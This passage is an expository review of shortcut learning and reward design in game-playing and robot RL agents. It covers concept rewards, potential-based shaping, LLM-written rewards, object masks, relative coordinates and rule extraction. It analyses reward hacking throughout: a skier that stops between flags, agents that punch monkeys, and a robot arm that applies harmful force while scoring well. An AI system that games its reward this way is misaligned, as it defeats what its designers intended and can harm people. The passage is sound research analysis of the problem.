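An untrained Pong agent rarely gets a reward for winning a point. Delfosse and colleagues estimate that each attempt to return the ball has about a 3 percent chance (6/156 × 0.78) of winning the point. The ball has to hit one of the paddle's 6 outer pixels to come off steeply, the paddle covers a range of 156 pixels, and about 78 percent of steep shots get past the opponent. The agent needs about 33 attempts of about 60 steps each, or roughly 2,000 steps, to win a point. In their experiment, a random agent needed 2,230 steps.

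With the extra reward for staying near the ball, an agent at the start of training made a winning shot every 820 steps, 2.7 times as often as without it. This makes early learning easier, but the guided agents ended up playing no better than the unguided ones.

Delfosse and colleagues also write that agents with this reward "do not rely on the enemy to master the game". No published figure supports this. Their chart for the Pong reward shows only how often the agent scores, and the guided agents could not see the opponent anyway. The missing experiment would give an agent all 30 concepts, train it with the extra reward, and test it against the lazy enemy.

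The concept reward may help because it penalizes every pixel of the gap between the paddle and the ball. The game doesn't penalize a gap of up to 8 pixels, since the paddle still hits the ball. By the earlier illustrative estimate, an agent that copies the opponent is typically about 3 pixels away from the ball. At a weight of −0.01, its concept penalty is about 1.9 over a rally of 60 steps. Missing one ball in 20 lowers its game reward by only about 0.1 per point, since a miss turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. The concept reward would therefore make following the ball clearly better than following the opponent.

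But the same reward also discourages steep shots. When the paddle hits the ball with its outer 3 pixels, its centre is 5 to 8 pixels away from the ball. At a weight of −0.01, the penalty at the moment of contact is at most 0.08, which is small compared with a point. At a weight of −0.2, it would be up to 1.6, and the agent might do better by returning flat shots forever.

### Kangaroo: moving along the route

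The main text of the SCoBot paper describes the Kangaroo reward as based on the distance from the mother kangaroo to the joey, but the printed code rewards progress along the route up, which is more useful. That route runs right on the lowest floor, left on the next, and so on. The code gives a reward of 1 for every pixel the kangaroo moves in the correct direction for its current floor and 0.2 for every pixel it climbs. It subtracts the same amounts for going back. A reward based only on distance to the joey would have penalized the agent for walking to a ladder on the far side of the screen.

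The guided agents completed the level in every evaluation, while the unguided SCoBots and the pixel agents did not complete it. This is the clearest success among the three games, but Delfosse and colleagues also removed ten actions, including every action that combines moving with punching, which may have made fighting less attractive. They did not test the reward change and the action change separately.

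The guided agents also outscored the unguided ones. But pixel agents in other experiments have scored more than three times as much by punching monkeys instead of rescuing the joey, so ranking agents by game score alone would favor the pixel agents.

### Skiing: standing between the flags

Skiing delays the reward for the flags and also penalizes the agent for time, with a reward between −3 and −7 at every step. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward for being close to both flags of the next pair, but the agent learned to stop between them.

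The reward is highest when the sum of the skier's distances to the two flags is smallest. Suppose the flags are at x = 60 and x = 92. A skier at 70 is 10 pixels from one flag and 22 from the other, and a skier at 80 is 20 and 12 pixels away, so the total is 32 in both cases. At 50 the total is 52. Every position between the flags therefore earns the best possible reward, and the agent collects it again at each step while it stays there.

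The researchers then added a reward for speed. The final agents averaged −6,530, up from about −23,000 without guidance. Delfosse and colleagues describe this as reaching human scores, which is a little generous, since the human-normalized score is 83. The spread over three runs is also large, at 3,326.

It isn't clear which reward produced this score. The appendix describes a reward for being near the flags, and the main text describes one for getting nearer. The difference matters because an agent that stands still earns nothing from the second version. The printed speed term uses the skier's vertical velocity, but the skier stays at the same height on the screen while the slope moves past, so a velocity calculated from screen positions would be zero. The program presumably measured speed in some other way.

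### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

An agent that stops between two flags is an example of an old problem. In an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm from 1998, a simulated cyclist received a small extra reward on its way to a goal, and learned to ride in circles to collect it repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this risk. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising each state s is, and pays the agent for changes in it:

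F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and γ is the discount factor. The proof consists of adding up these payments over a game, with the payment at step t discounted by γᵗ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)

Each term γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last potentials remain. If Φ is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as the game goes on, so the extra rewards add −Φ(s₀) to every policy's return from a given starting state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states the same result for the average over starting states. The extra rewards therefore don't change the difference in return between any two policies.

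In a game that ends, the potential of the final state remains in the total bonus, so policies that finish in different states could receive different bonuses. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential must therefore be zero in every final state. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowledge of how the game works, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, apart from rescaling the game's reward.

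In Pong, with Φ = −(gap between paddle and ball)/100 and γ = 0.99, an agent that moves the paddle from a gap of 20 pixels to 16 earns 0.99 × (−0.16) + 0.20 = 0.0416. Going back to 20 then earns −0.038. After discounting the second step, the round trip earns 0.00398, exactly what the agent would have earned by staying at a gap of 20 for two steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common simplification that loops earn no reward, since single steps in a loop can earn a large reward. The proof shows that looping cannot earn a higher total than standing still.

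In Skiing, the same idea would use nearness to the flags as the potential. The agent could no longer raise its return by standing between them, and the game's time penalty would still give it a reason to ski down the slope. The formula in the main text is close to this but leaves out the discount factor γ.

### What this means for Pong and Kangaroo

A potential can still change which policy an agent learns, because training seldom finds the exact best policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for agents that learn Q-values, these rewards affect the updates in the same way as starting with different Q-values. Such an agent with a potential based on the ball would start as if it had already learned that being level with the ball is good. SCoBots learn with PPO, so the proof doesn't cover them directly, but it suggests a similar effect.

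This could be enough in Pong, where following the ball and following the opponent earn nearly the same return. Training may settle on whichever strategy it finds first, and the potential favors following the ball early on. But it doesn't make that policy better relative to following the opponent, so it can't guarantee that the agent learns to follow the ball. The reward that Delfosse and colleagues describe does improve ball-following relative to the alternative, because it penalizes the gap itself, but it may interfere with steep shots.

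Potential-based rewards cannot fix the shortcut in Kangaroo. If punching monkeys is the best policy under the game's reward, it remains the best policy after adding any potential-based reward, and an agent that trains for long enough should go back to it. A repair has to change which policy is best, for instance by penalizing punches or by making the reward for climbing large enough to outweigh the reward for punching.

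The reward that worked in Kangaroo looks at first like a potential, because it pays for progress and charges for going back. But it also leaves out γ, and this changes more than one might think:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The last term adds 1 percent of the potential to the reward at every step. A kangaroo that has collected 300 points of progress receives 3 more for every step it stays there, so it is rewarded just for being high up. When the kangaroo loses a life and restarts at the bottom, the code gives zero reward instead of a penalty, so the kangaroo can earn the same progress again.

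These differences may have made climbing the better policy. The unguided SCoBots may also have been stuck, since they scored less than the guided ones even by the game's own reward. In that case, a strict potential might have helped them just as much. Longer training with a strict potential would distinguish the two explanations. If the agents eventually went back to punching, that would show that the change to the reward mattered.

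Someone who sees that the agent is doing the wrong thing but cannot say how to correct the reward could use preferences instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a human-written reward and learns a correction from people's choices between recorded examples of behaviour. Unlike potential-based shaping, this correction can change which policy is best.

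### Rewards written by a language model

Writing concept rewards takes time, and people easily get them wrong, as the Skiing example shows. *OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write them. The model received a short description of the game and the definitions of its objects from OCAtari, but no score. It first wrote functions for relations between objects, such as whether two collide, then used these to write a reward function and rescaled the reward to lie between −1 and 1.

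The researchers trained pixel agents with PPO for 10 million frames on this reward alone, then measured the game's score. In a simpler version, the language model wrote the reward without first being asked for relations. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Game | Trained on the game's reward | Language model's reward, relations first | Language model's reward, written directly |
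|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 |

The agents nearly matched the ordinary ones in Freeway. The Pong result is less certain, because the paper's text describes the two versions of the reward as equivalent while the scores in its table are 32 points apart. The zero in Freeway comes from a bug in the directly written code, which failed to find the player's chicken.

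Since the rewards are short programs, a person can look for faults before training an agent, and there are several:

- **Skiing:** The code pays 0.5 at every step in which the skier is horizontally between two flags, wherever the flags are on the screen, and never charges for time. An agent could line up with a pair of flags and stop. This is the same mistake that Delfosse and colleagues made by hand, and the agents' score, well below that of random play, fits it.
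- **Pong:** The code pays 0.1 whenever the ball touches a paddle, including the opponent's. Five exchanges pay as much as winning a point, so a long rally of flat shots could earn more than a win.
- **Freeway:** At every step, the code pays up to 0.1 depending on how far the chicken has got, plus 1 at the top. A steady crossing earns about 0.05 per step and the bonus, so if it takes more than 20 steps, stopping just before the top would earn more than crossing again. The agents crossed about 32 times anyway, so a flaw in a reward doesn't always show up in the behaviour.

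In Seaquest, the language model's reward function rewards agents for picking up each diver, but the game does not. The agents may therefore score lower partly because they pursue the goals in the game's description. Kaufmann and colleagues measured only the game's score, which isn't enough to test this.

Most later work on rewards written by language models uses simulated robots instead of Atari games. One line of work improves the reward over several rounds, while OCALM writes it once. According to *RDA* (2026), the earlier method Eureka revises its rewards using only statistics, such as the average of each part of the reward, whereas RDA has a vision-language model watch the agent and look for what went wrong. For example, a skier who stands between the flags would have excellent statistics for the flag reward, but anyone watching would see the problem.

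Another safeguard is to have a model guide a potential instead of the reward itself, as in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). Rewards written by language models generally do not have the potential-based form, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026). A bad potential may slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best, even if the model revises it during training. Like a handwritten potential, it also can't correct a bad reward.

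The broadest comparison so far is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh. They rebuilt 14 methods in one framework, compared six of them on robot tasks, and tested 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. CARD, one of the 14 methods, includes a check that takes little compute and would suit the Atari rewards. Before training, it tests whether a new reward ranks earlier successful attempts above failed ones. Comparing a recording of a skier who stops between the flags with one of a skier who finishes the run would probably have exposed the flaw in the Skiing rewards.

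Two of the researchers also rated videos of the trained robots and found that high scores often came from strange behaviour. Nine of 67 policies for humanoid robots earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot that the researchers had programmed to hop backwards scored about as well. In a task where a robot arm scratches a patient's itch, a policy with a good score once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

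The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated only weakly with the benchmark in the assistance tasks (0.36) and the humanoid tasks (0.26). Force and speed are hard to judge from a video, so a vision-language model given the same video would probably miss them too. A concept reward could penalize excessive force directly, but only if the list of concepts included force.

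## Repair by changing how the agent represents the game

Pruning and concept rewards only work if a person knows which concept to remove or reward. Researchers at Darmstadt have also tried giving the agent the same list of objects in a different form, or extracting the game's rules so that an agent could plan with them. These methods don't require anyone to suspect in advance that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle, which would help greatly in an unfamiliar game.

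### Masking everything but the objects

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) change only the images given to an ordinary pixel agent. Their method, OCCAM, blacks out every pixel outside the boxes around the objects. The network still receives the last four frames and learns with PPO. The researchers compared four masks that keep different amounts of each object.

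| Mask | What the network sees | What the mask keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| object mask | each object as the game draws it | background |
| binary mask | a plain white box for each object | background, colour, shape and type |
| class mask | a box shaded by type of object | background, colour and shape |
| planes | a separate black-and-white image for each type | background, colour and shape |

None of the masks removes the opponent in Pong, but the masked agents held up far better against the lazy enemy than the pixel agent. Their scores match those of the masked agents in the May 2025 study after rounding, so the two papers probably describe the same agents and are not independent evidence.

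The table shows how three of the masks did in other games. In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a river and shoots at targets.

| Game | Pixel agent | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, ordinary | 96 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Boxing, players recoloured | −2 | 77 | 96 | 99 |
| Riverraid, ordinary | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 7,954 |
| Riverraid, new colours | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 | 7,995 |
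| Riverraid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 2,932 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, ordinary | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 7,188 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 168 | 435 | 426 | 264 |

Masks work very well against changes in colour, though the object mask is the weakest of the three in Boxing because it preserves the boxers' appearance. Masks do not help when the game itself changes, and in Riverraid they do harm. The river is background, so the masks remove it and the agents have to learn from experience where it runs. This replaces a dependence on colour with a dependence on the river's usual course. When the river became a straight line, the masked agents lost about two thirds of their score, while the pixel agent lost 15 percent.

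Sorting objects by type can also backfire. In a version of Amidar where pigs replace the enemy warriors, the planes agent's score fell from 526 to 108, while the binary-mask agent scored 531. Perhaps the software classified the pigs as a different type, so they appeared in an image where the network had never seen an enemy.

It is less clear why masks help in Pong. Blüml and colleagues argue that networks rely on whichever cue is easiest to extract, and that image networks most easily relate things that are close together. The ball is next to the paddle when the agent has to hit it, while the opponent is on the other side of the screen. But the pixel agent has the same kind of network, so this alone does not explain why masks help, and Pong has hardly any background to remove. The masks may make the tiny ball stand out more, which would fit Neuwirth and Riley's experience with a larger ball.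 No experiment in the paper separates these explanations.

Blüml and colleagues see their results as evidence that the Pong shortcut can be repaired without named concepts. The scores support this, but people still can't read the masked agent's policy, so the only way to find out which cues it has learned is to test it on more altered games. The masks came from OCAtari's object boxes, so results might be worse with a less accurate detector.

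*Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), a later study by largely the same researchers, found that agents given both the planes and the raw image were more robust than agents given the image alone, and learned from fewer frames. Including the raw image would restore the river in Riverraid, but also any misleading background.

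### Measuring positions from the player

Derstroff and colleagues keep the list of objects and change its coordinates. Instead of the distance from the corner of the screen, the agent receives each object's position and velocity relative to one chosen object, the anchor:

Δpᵢ = R(pᵢ − pₐ)
Δvᵢ = R(vᵢ − vₐ)

Here pᵢ and vᵢ are the position and velocity of object i, and pₐ and vₐ are those of the anchor. R rotates the scene so that the anchor always faces the same way. In an Atari game the player has no meaningful heading, so R changes nothing and the formulas are plain subtractions.

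In the Pong frame described at the start, the agent's paddle was at (140, 96), the opponent's at (16, 118) and the ball at (84, 121). With the agent's paddle as the anchor, that paddle is at (0, 0), the opponent's at (−124, 22) and the ball at (−56, 25). If the whole picture moves 10 pixels to the right, all the absolute x-coordinates change but the relative ones stay the same.

The proof covers rotations as well as shifts. Suppose someone rotates the whole scene by G and then shifts it by b. Each position p becomes Gp + b. The anchor has turned too, so R becomes RGᵀ, where Gᵀ is the rotation that undoes G. The agent then receives

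RGᵀ[(Gpᵢ + b) − (Gpₐ + b)] = RGᵀG(pᵢ − pₐ) = R(pᵢ − pₐ)

The shift cancels in the subtraction, and GᵀG cancels because it is a rotation followed by its reverse. Velocities work the same way. The agent's input is therefore unchanged, and so are its action probabilities.

The relative list is also short, with 4n positions and velocities for n objects, compared with the 2n² + 4n concepts counted earlier for a SCoBot. For ten objects, that is 40 against 240. The agent can still compute the distance between any two objects by subtracting one entry from another, which cancels the anchor. However, the list no longer shows where the player is on the screen unless it includes something that stands still.

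Derstroff and colleagues trained agents on 13 Atari games, with five training runs each. The table gives the interquartile mean of the human-normalized scores, where 1 is the human reference player's score, and the share of performance that agents lost on shifted and altered versions of the games without retraining. The shifted and altered versions cover ten games each, but not the same ten.

| Agent | Normalized score | Loss, shifted screen | Loss, altered games |
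|---|---|---|---|
| transformer, absolute coordinates | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| transformer, relative coordinates | 1.10 | about 1% | 4% |
| object-vector agent, absolute coordinates | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| object-vector agent, relative coordinates | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| pixel agent | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |

Much of the transformer's gain from relative coordinates came from a few games. Its score rose from 10,848 to 213,542 in Asterix and from −11 to 90 in Boxing. It scored lower with relative coordinates in Pong and in Kangaroo, where a single training run had raised its average with absolute coordinates. Derstroff and colleagues suspect that Pong is harder without absolute positions, but the simpler object-vector agent played it equally well with both kinds of coordinates.

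The near-zero losses on the shifted screen follow from the proof and mainly confirm that the software works. The altered games are a better test because many of them change more than the picture's position. When the cars in Freeway stopped and left a tunnel for the chicken, both agents with relative coordinates still scored 32. With absolute coordinates, the transformer fell from 31 to 8 and the object-vector agent from 31 to 0. But in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, the transformer with relative coordinates fell from 2,449 to 214, because the object list leaves out the walls whether coordinates are relative or absolute.

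Pong is the most interesting case for shortcuts because the agents with relative coordinates kept their scores when the enemy was hidden, even though nobody had pruned anything. The proof does not explain this, since hiding one paddle does not shift the whole scene.

Relative coordinates do not make the shortcut harder to learn. The opponent's relative height is the same quantity as D(Enemy, Player).y, which the unguided SCoBot's tree used to choose its moves. Unguided SCoBots still learned the shortcut when they had this distance and the equivalent distance for the ball, along with absolute positions.

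Derstroff and colleagues did not test the lazy enemy, which stands in the wrong place instead of disappearing. Without that test, the result shows that these agents can play without the opponent, but not that they ignore it when it is visible.

### Choosing the object to measure from

The proof holds for any anchor, so it doesn't help a designer choose one. Derstroff and colleagues built a small game called Tag to test how much the choice matters. The player moves around a 10-by-10-unit arena and has to catch a target that steers away from it, by getting within 1 unit. Five distractors move like the target and differ from it only in colour, and two landmarks stand still. After each catch, the target and distractors reappear elsewhere. The table shows the average number of catches in 500 steps.

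| Anchor | Transformer | Object-vector agent |
|---|---|---|
| player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| none (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Measuring positions from a landmark is almost useless, even though, like measuring from the player, it makes the input unaffected by shifts of the whole arena. A landmark never moves, so subtracting its position changes every coordinate by a constant. Ignoring rotation, if the player is at (2, 3), the target at (5, 7) and the landmark at (2.5, 2.5), an agent that measures from the player reads the target's position as (3, 4), which is the direction to go. An agent that measures from the landmark reads (−0.5, 0.5) for the player and (2.5, 4.5) for the target, and has to learn to subtract one from the other. Measuring from a distractor is worse, because its wandering changes all the coordinates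 for reasons unrelated to the chase.

The gain therefore comes mostly from giving the agent the relation that its decision depends on, and someone has to know which relation that is. Derstroff and colleagues chose each anchor by hand, using the player in Atari and the ball in a table football simulation, and they name automatic selection as future work. Choosing an anchor requires less knowledge than pruning, since measuring from the object the agent controls is a sensible default in most games. Derstroff and colleagues also assumed perfect object detection, and the method needs the anchor in every frame. A detector that lost the player would corrupt the whole list.

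With a good anchor, the transformer, which was trained with five distractors, made about 22 catches whether it was tested with none or ten.

### Learning the rules of the game

An agent that knew what makes the ball move would have no use for the opponent's paddle as a clue to where the ball is. Dillies and colleagues built COMET to extract such rules from a running game. It works as follows:

1. An agent or a person plays, and the program records the pictures, the actions and the contents of the console's memory. In the tests, a person played one game of about 8,000 steps.
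2. An object detector lists the objects in each picture with their properties.
3. For each property, COMET looks for an equation that calculates it from memory. It may find that the ball's height equals the value of one memory cell minus 14.
4. For each cell in these equations, it looks for an equation that gives the cell's next value and for the condition under which the value changes. The cell for the ball's height, for instance, grows by the value of another cell at every step.
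5. If a new cell turns up in an equation, COMET adds it to the list and repeats step 4. The search has to end because the memory is finite.
6. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the equations and names the cells. In the example, it correctly named the second cell the ball's vertical velocity.

Steps 3 and 4 use symbolic regression, which searches many formulas, favoring short ones that fit the data. To check the results, Dillies and colleagues compared the cells with published notes on the games' memory and changed some values by hand. For example, setting the ball's horizontal speed to zero should make it move only up and down. COMET found the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds in Pong. In Freeway, it found that some cars move only every third or fourth frame and identified the counters that control this.

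Its mistake in Pong, the equation that moves the opponent's paddle at the ball's vertical speed, comes from the preference for short formulas. This equation takes one addition, while the real rule compares two heights and has two cases. Recording more games would add more of the rare steps in which the two rules disagree, but their share of the data would stay the same.

Dillies and colleagues therefore propose letting COMET change values in the game's memory. Suppose the ball is 20 pixels lower than the opponent's paddle and COMET writes a zero into memory cell 56, which holds the ball's vertical speed, so that the ball flies horizontally. Under COMET's equation the paddle should stop at once, but under the real rule it should keep moving down until it is level with the ball. A few steps of play would distinguish the two rules, which 8,000 recorded steps could not do.

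They also suggest having a language model choose the more sensible rule. This would probably work for a well-known game like Pong, but in an unfamiliar game the model's choice would be a guess.

A smaller error in Freeway has the same cause. One memory cell holds −1 until the game ends, and COMET used it as the speed of the cars, but changing the cell does not change their speed. Interference would expose this error too, though Dillies and colleagues note that it would be simpler to penalize equations for using a variable where a constant will do.

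COMET's error would probably do less damage than an agent's shortcut. COMET's equations are right about the ball, so an agent that planned its moves with them would go wrong only in predicting the opponent. This is speculation, because Dillies and colleagues extracted rules for two games but did not train an agent on them. COMET also needs access to the game's memory. Dillies and colleagues argue that this is less of a restriction than it seems, because most agents do at least some of their training in a simulator.

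### Training in varied conditions

The simple alternative is to leave the agent as it is and vary its training, as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun by moving the coin in a small share of levels. The source of the misleading correlation determines what has to vary.

Sometimes the agent creates the shortcut itself. In *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023), an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. Once it has learned to take the upper path for one colour and the lower path for the other, it can work out the goal from its location and forget the signal. When the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze that pushed agents from one path to the other, agents trained with PPO went to the wrong goal. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the agent's own policy links its location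 to the correct goal.

Their remedies give the agent more varied experience. DQN, which learns from a store of past moves, coped with the ice when the store held 100,000 moves, but did worse when it held only the latest 10,000, nearly all of which came from the same habit. PPO agents coped when a random action replaced their own 20 percent of the time. The same noise was not enough in another test, where an agent must fetch a key before walking down a corridor to a door.

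Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, traces part of the problem to the training signal. Policies can learn from Q-values or from the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the situation. The advantage can be written as

A = (1 − P)(Q − Q′)

where P is the probability of this state and action among all the cases that the agent treats as the same, and Q′ is the average value of the other cases. Suppose an agent at the door looks only at its location, and in 99 percent of cases it has the key and walks on. That case gets a factor of 0.01. The rare case without the key gets a factor close to 1, so it still has a strong influence on training. In three simple environments, agents that learned from advantages coped with unusual routes and agents that learned from Q-values did not. But PPO normally uses advantages as well, and it failed in the earlier experiments. Suau finds that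 details such as the number of samples per update matter a great deal, which may account for the difference.

None of this would break the link between the opponent and the ball in Pong, because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball even when the agent moves at random. Adding random moves to training therefore can't help. Breaking the link requires varying the opponent's behavior.

It is hard to say how often the opponent must behave unusually in training to stop the agent from copying it. Suppose a copying agent earns 1 in ordinary games and 0 against a lazy enemy, while an agent that follows the ball earns 1 in both. If 2 percent of training games have a lazy enemy, the copying agent averages 0.98, and training may well stop there.

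*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes choosing training games by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a game and the return the agent gets. The copying agent's regret is 0 in ordinary games and 1 against the lazy enemy, so a program that looks for high regret would train it against the lazy enemy until it learned to follow the ball. The paper proves that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available games. The proof assumes that the agent can tell which version of the game it is in. In grid-world experiments, agents trained with existing regret-based methods were less prone to proxy goals than agents trained with ordinary random variation, though they still failed in some cases.

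The guarantee covers only games the program can choose from. Someone still has to build an opponent that can stand still, though they don't need to know that this is the change that matters. A designer could make everything in the game adjustable and leave the search to the program. Extracted rules like COMET's could also help, since researchers can use them to rewrite a game so that it runs fast. An early rewrite of Pong ran 30 to 100 times faster than the original.

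Varied training also works with readable agents. One could retrain an unguided SCoBot on a mixture of ordinary and lazy opponents and see whether the question about the two paddles disappears from its tree. If the question stays, the agent may have found a legitimate use for it, such as aiming. To find out, one could test the agent against an opponent that was not in the mixture, such as the one in HackAtari that moves in parallel with the agent's paddle.

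## Use beyond Atari games

Atari games are an easy setting for building readable agents because a program can read the objects from the console's memory, there are usually only a few of them, and most have everyday names. A kitchen robot gets a camera image full of clutter. For something like a SCoBot to work there, a program has to find the objects in realistic images, and someone has to supply a concept for everything that matters. Training also has to remain computationally practical as the number of objects grows, and a person has to be able to understand how the trained agent makes decisions.

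### Finding objects in realistic images

Many researchers now train agents to learn objects as part of a world model, a network that predicts what an agent will see and what reward it will get after each action. The agent can practise or plan using these predictions. DreamerV3, a widely used world model, compresses each image into one code for the whole scene, while an object-centric world model keeps a separate code for each object and predicts how each one will change.

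*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano et al., 2025) introduces an object-centric world model called DLPWM. It represents an image as a set of particles, each with a position, depth, size, transparency and appearance code, which it learns without labels by reconstructing the image. The researchers tested it on a simulated robot arm that has to lift a cube, and on a variant where the object could be a cube, a ring or an L-shape in one of three colours. They used seven of the nine combinations of shape and colour for training and kept the other two for testing.

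DLPWM reconstructed the images well. On a measure of how different two images look, where lower is better, it scored 0.064 on the new combinations, compared with 0.096 for DreamerV3. But the robot that learned from the particles did worse than the one that used DreamerV3. The particle-based robot learned to reach for the cube within about 100,000 steps, then struggled to grasp and lift it.

To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm touched the object. The codes for the object's position, size and appearance began to shift up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was close but had not yet affected the object. They should not have changed until contact. The researchers suspect that this drift made the policy's training unstable, but they ran each setup only twice and did not test the explanation directly.

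This kind of error would badly affect a SCoBot. A rule such as "close the gripper when the cube is less than 2 centimetres away" depends on the cube's position just when the estimate drifts. Unlike the random noise that Delfosse and colleagues added to Atari positions, this error recurs every time the arm approaches. Ferraro and colleagues propose giving the policy a running average of each code, and they suggest supplying the raw code as well because the average lags behind real changes. An average that gives the newest frame a weight of 0.2 would smooth out brief errors, but after a real jump of 10 pixels it would move only 2 pixels after one frame and 6.7 after five.

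*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) reports somewhat better results on a similar lifting task. Its agent, ObjectZero, tries out possible sequences of moves in its world model before choosing one. ObjectZero slightly outperformed DreamerV3, whereas Ferraro and colleagues' model did worse than DreamerV3, so the result seems to depend on how an agent learns and uses objects. But ObjectZero only matched EfficientZeroV2, the method it extends, which plans in the same way without separating the objects, so knowing the objects did not improve the robot's performance in that comparison. Vakhitov and colleagues consider the difficulty of splitting complex, realistic scenes into objects a major barrier to using the method in the real world.

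Part of the same team then built COMET, which is unrelated to the program of the same name that Dillies and colleagues use to extract game rules. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight tasks, from simple coloured shapes to simulated robot arms and a shooting game. COMET had the highest average score early in training. The average divides each score by the best result any tested method reached on that task, so it can't be compared with human-normalized scores.

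COMET did best on tasks with one target among several distracting shapes. It did only moderately well at lifting a block and pushing a cube, where another object-centric method did better. The researchers think this is because their object extractor sometimes merged the cube with the background. This error is worse for a SCoBot than a slightly wrong position, because the merged cube has no position, so every distance to it disappears from the list of concepts.

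The extractor for these two robot tasks learned from 300,000 images per task of a robot moving at random. A random arm presumably almost never lifts a block, so few of those images would show a block in the gripper. Grandien and colleagues had the same problem with their Atari detector, which learned from a random player.

Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by training the extractor along with the agent. Their agent, STICA, beat earlier agents on an object-centric benchmark and a set of navigation tasks with a first-person camera. To help the extractor, they encode everything that never changes, such as the layout of the scene, separately and withhold that code from the policy. This carries the same risk as blacking out the background in Atari games, which badly hurt agents' performance in Riverraid.

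A general-purpose model that already recognises many kinds of objects would not need training images from the task. In *CDE*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well such a model works for a robot with a camera on its wrist. They gave a language model the task description, for instance "Open the microwave door", and it output the object to look for, "microwave door handle". A vision model then produced a segmentation mask, which marks that object's pixels.

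They compared these masks with perfect ones from the simulator by dividing the area that both masks cover by the area that at least one of them covers. A score of 1 means the masks are identical. Two 100-pixel masks that share 50 pixels would score 50/150, or 0.33.

| Task | Overlap with the perfect mask |
|---|---|
| lift a cube | 0.910 |
| flip a light switch | 0.657 |
| open a microwave | 0.228 |
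| open a cabinet | 0.170 |
| turn a knob | 0.007 |

The vision model easily handled a cube on an empty table, but in the kitchen it almost never marked the right pixels for the knob, so the concept "distance from gripper to knob" would have been meaningless there. Newer vision models may do much better. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that one of these, SAM3, could supply object lists for their own agents, but didn't try it.

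### Concepts for things without names

Even with a perfect detector, SCoBots would have no concept for the maze that the agent has to navigate in Ms. Pac-Man. Delfosse and colleagues see handling mazes and platforms as an important next step and suggest including path-finding methods such as A*, which finds the shortest route between two points.

The gap matters because straight-line distance can be misleading in a maze. A ghost 10 pixels away on the other side of a wall might be 80 pixels away along the corridors, so a rule to flee when a ghost is within 15 pixels would make the player run from a harmless ghost. A path-finding concept would give the distance as 80. It would also be correct in a new maze, as long as the program had the positions of the new walls, so a rule that used it might still work in the altered mazes where the SCoBots failed. But somebody has to notice that the concept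 is missing and write the program for it.

Masks are one way around this work. A mask needs no formula, and the same kind of mask can describe a door handle or a cube. Mao and colleagues call their masks concepts, but they don't use them as a bottleneck. Their policy receives the camera image. During training, a part of the network has to reproduce the mask from the policy's internal code, which pushes the code to include information about the object. The error in this reproduction also serves as an extra reward:

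total reward = task reward + γ × min(error, 1)

In this formula, γ sets the size of the extra reward and is not the discount factor. The error is high for views of the object that the network hasn't learned, so the robot earns more by looking at the object from unfamiliar positions. The reward shrinks as the network learns. The policy also has a second internal code for frames in which the object is out of view, because a robot that can't see the handle has to search for it.

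When CDE used the vision model's masks, it beat the alternatives in four of the five tasks, including turning the knob. The knob result is odd because the masks had an overlap of only 0.007. That figure may understate their quality, since the vision model marked each frame separately for the comparison but tracked the object from the first frame during training. The extra reward may also work partly as a general incentive to explore. Without it, the average success rate over the five tasks fell from 88 to 44 percent.

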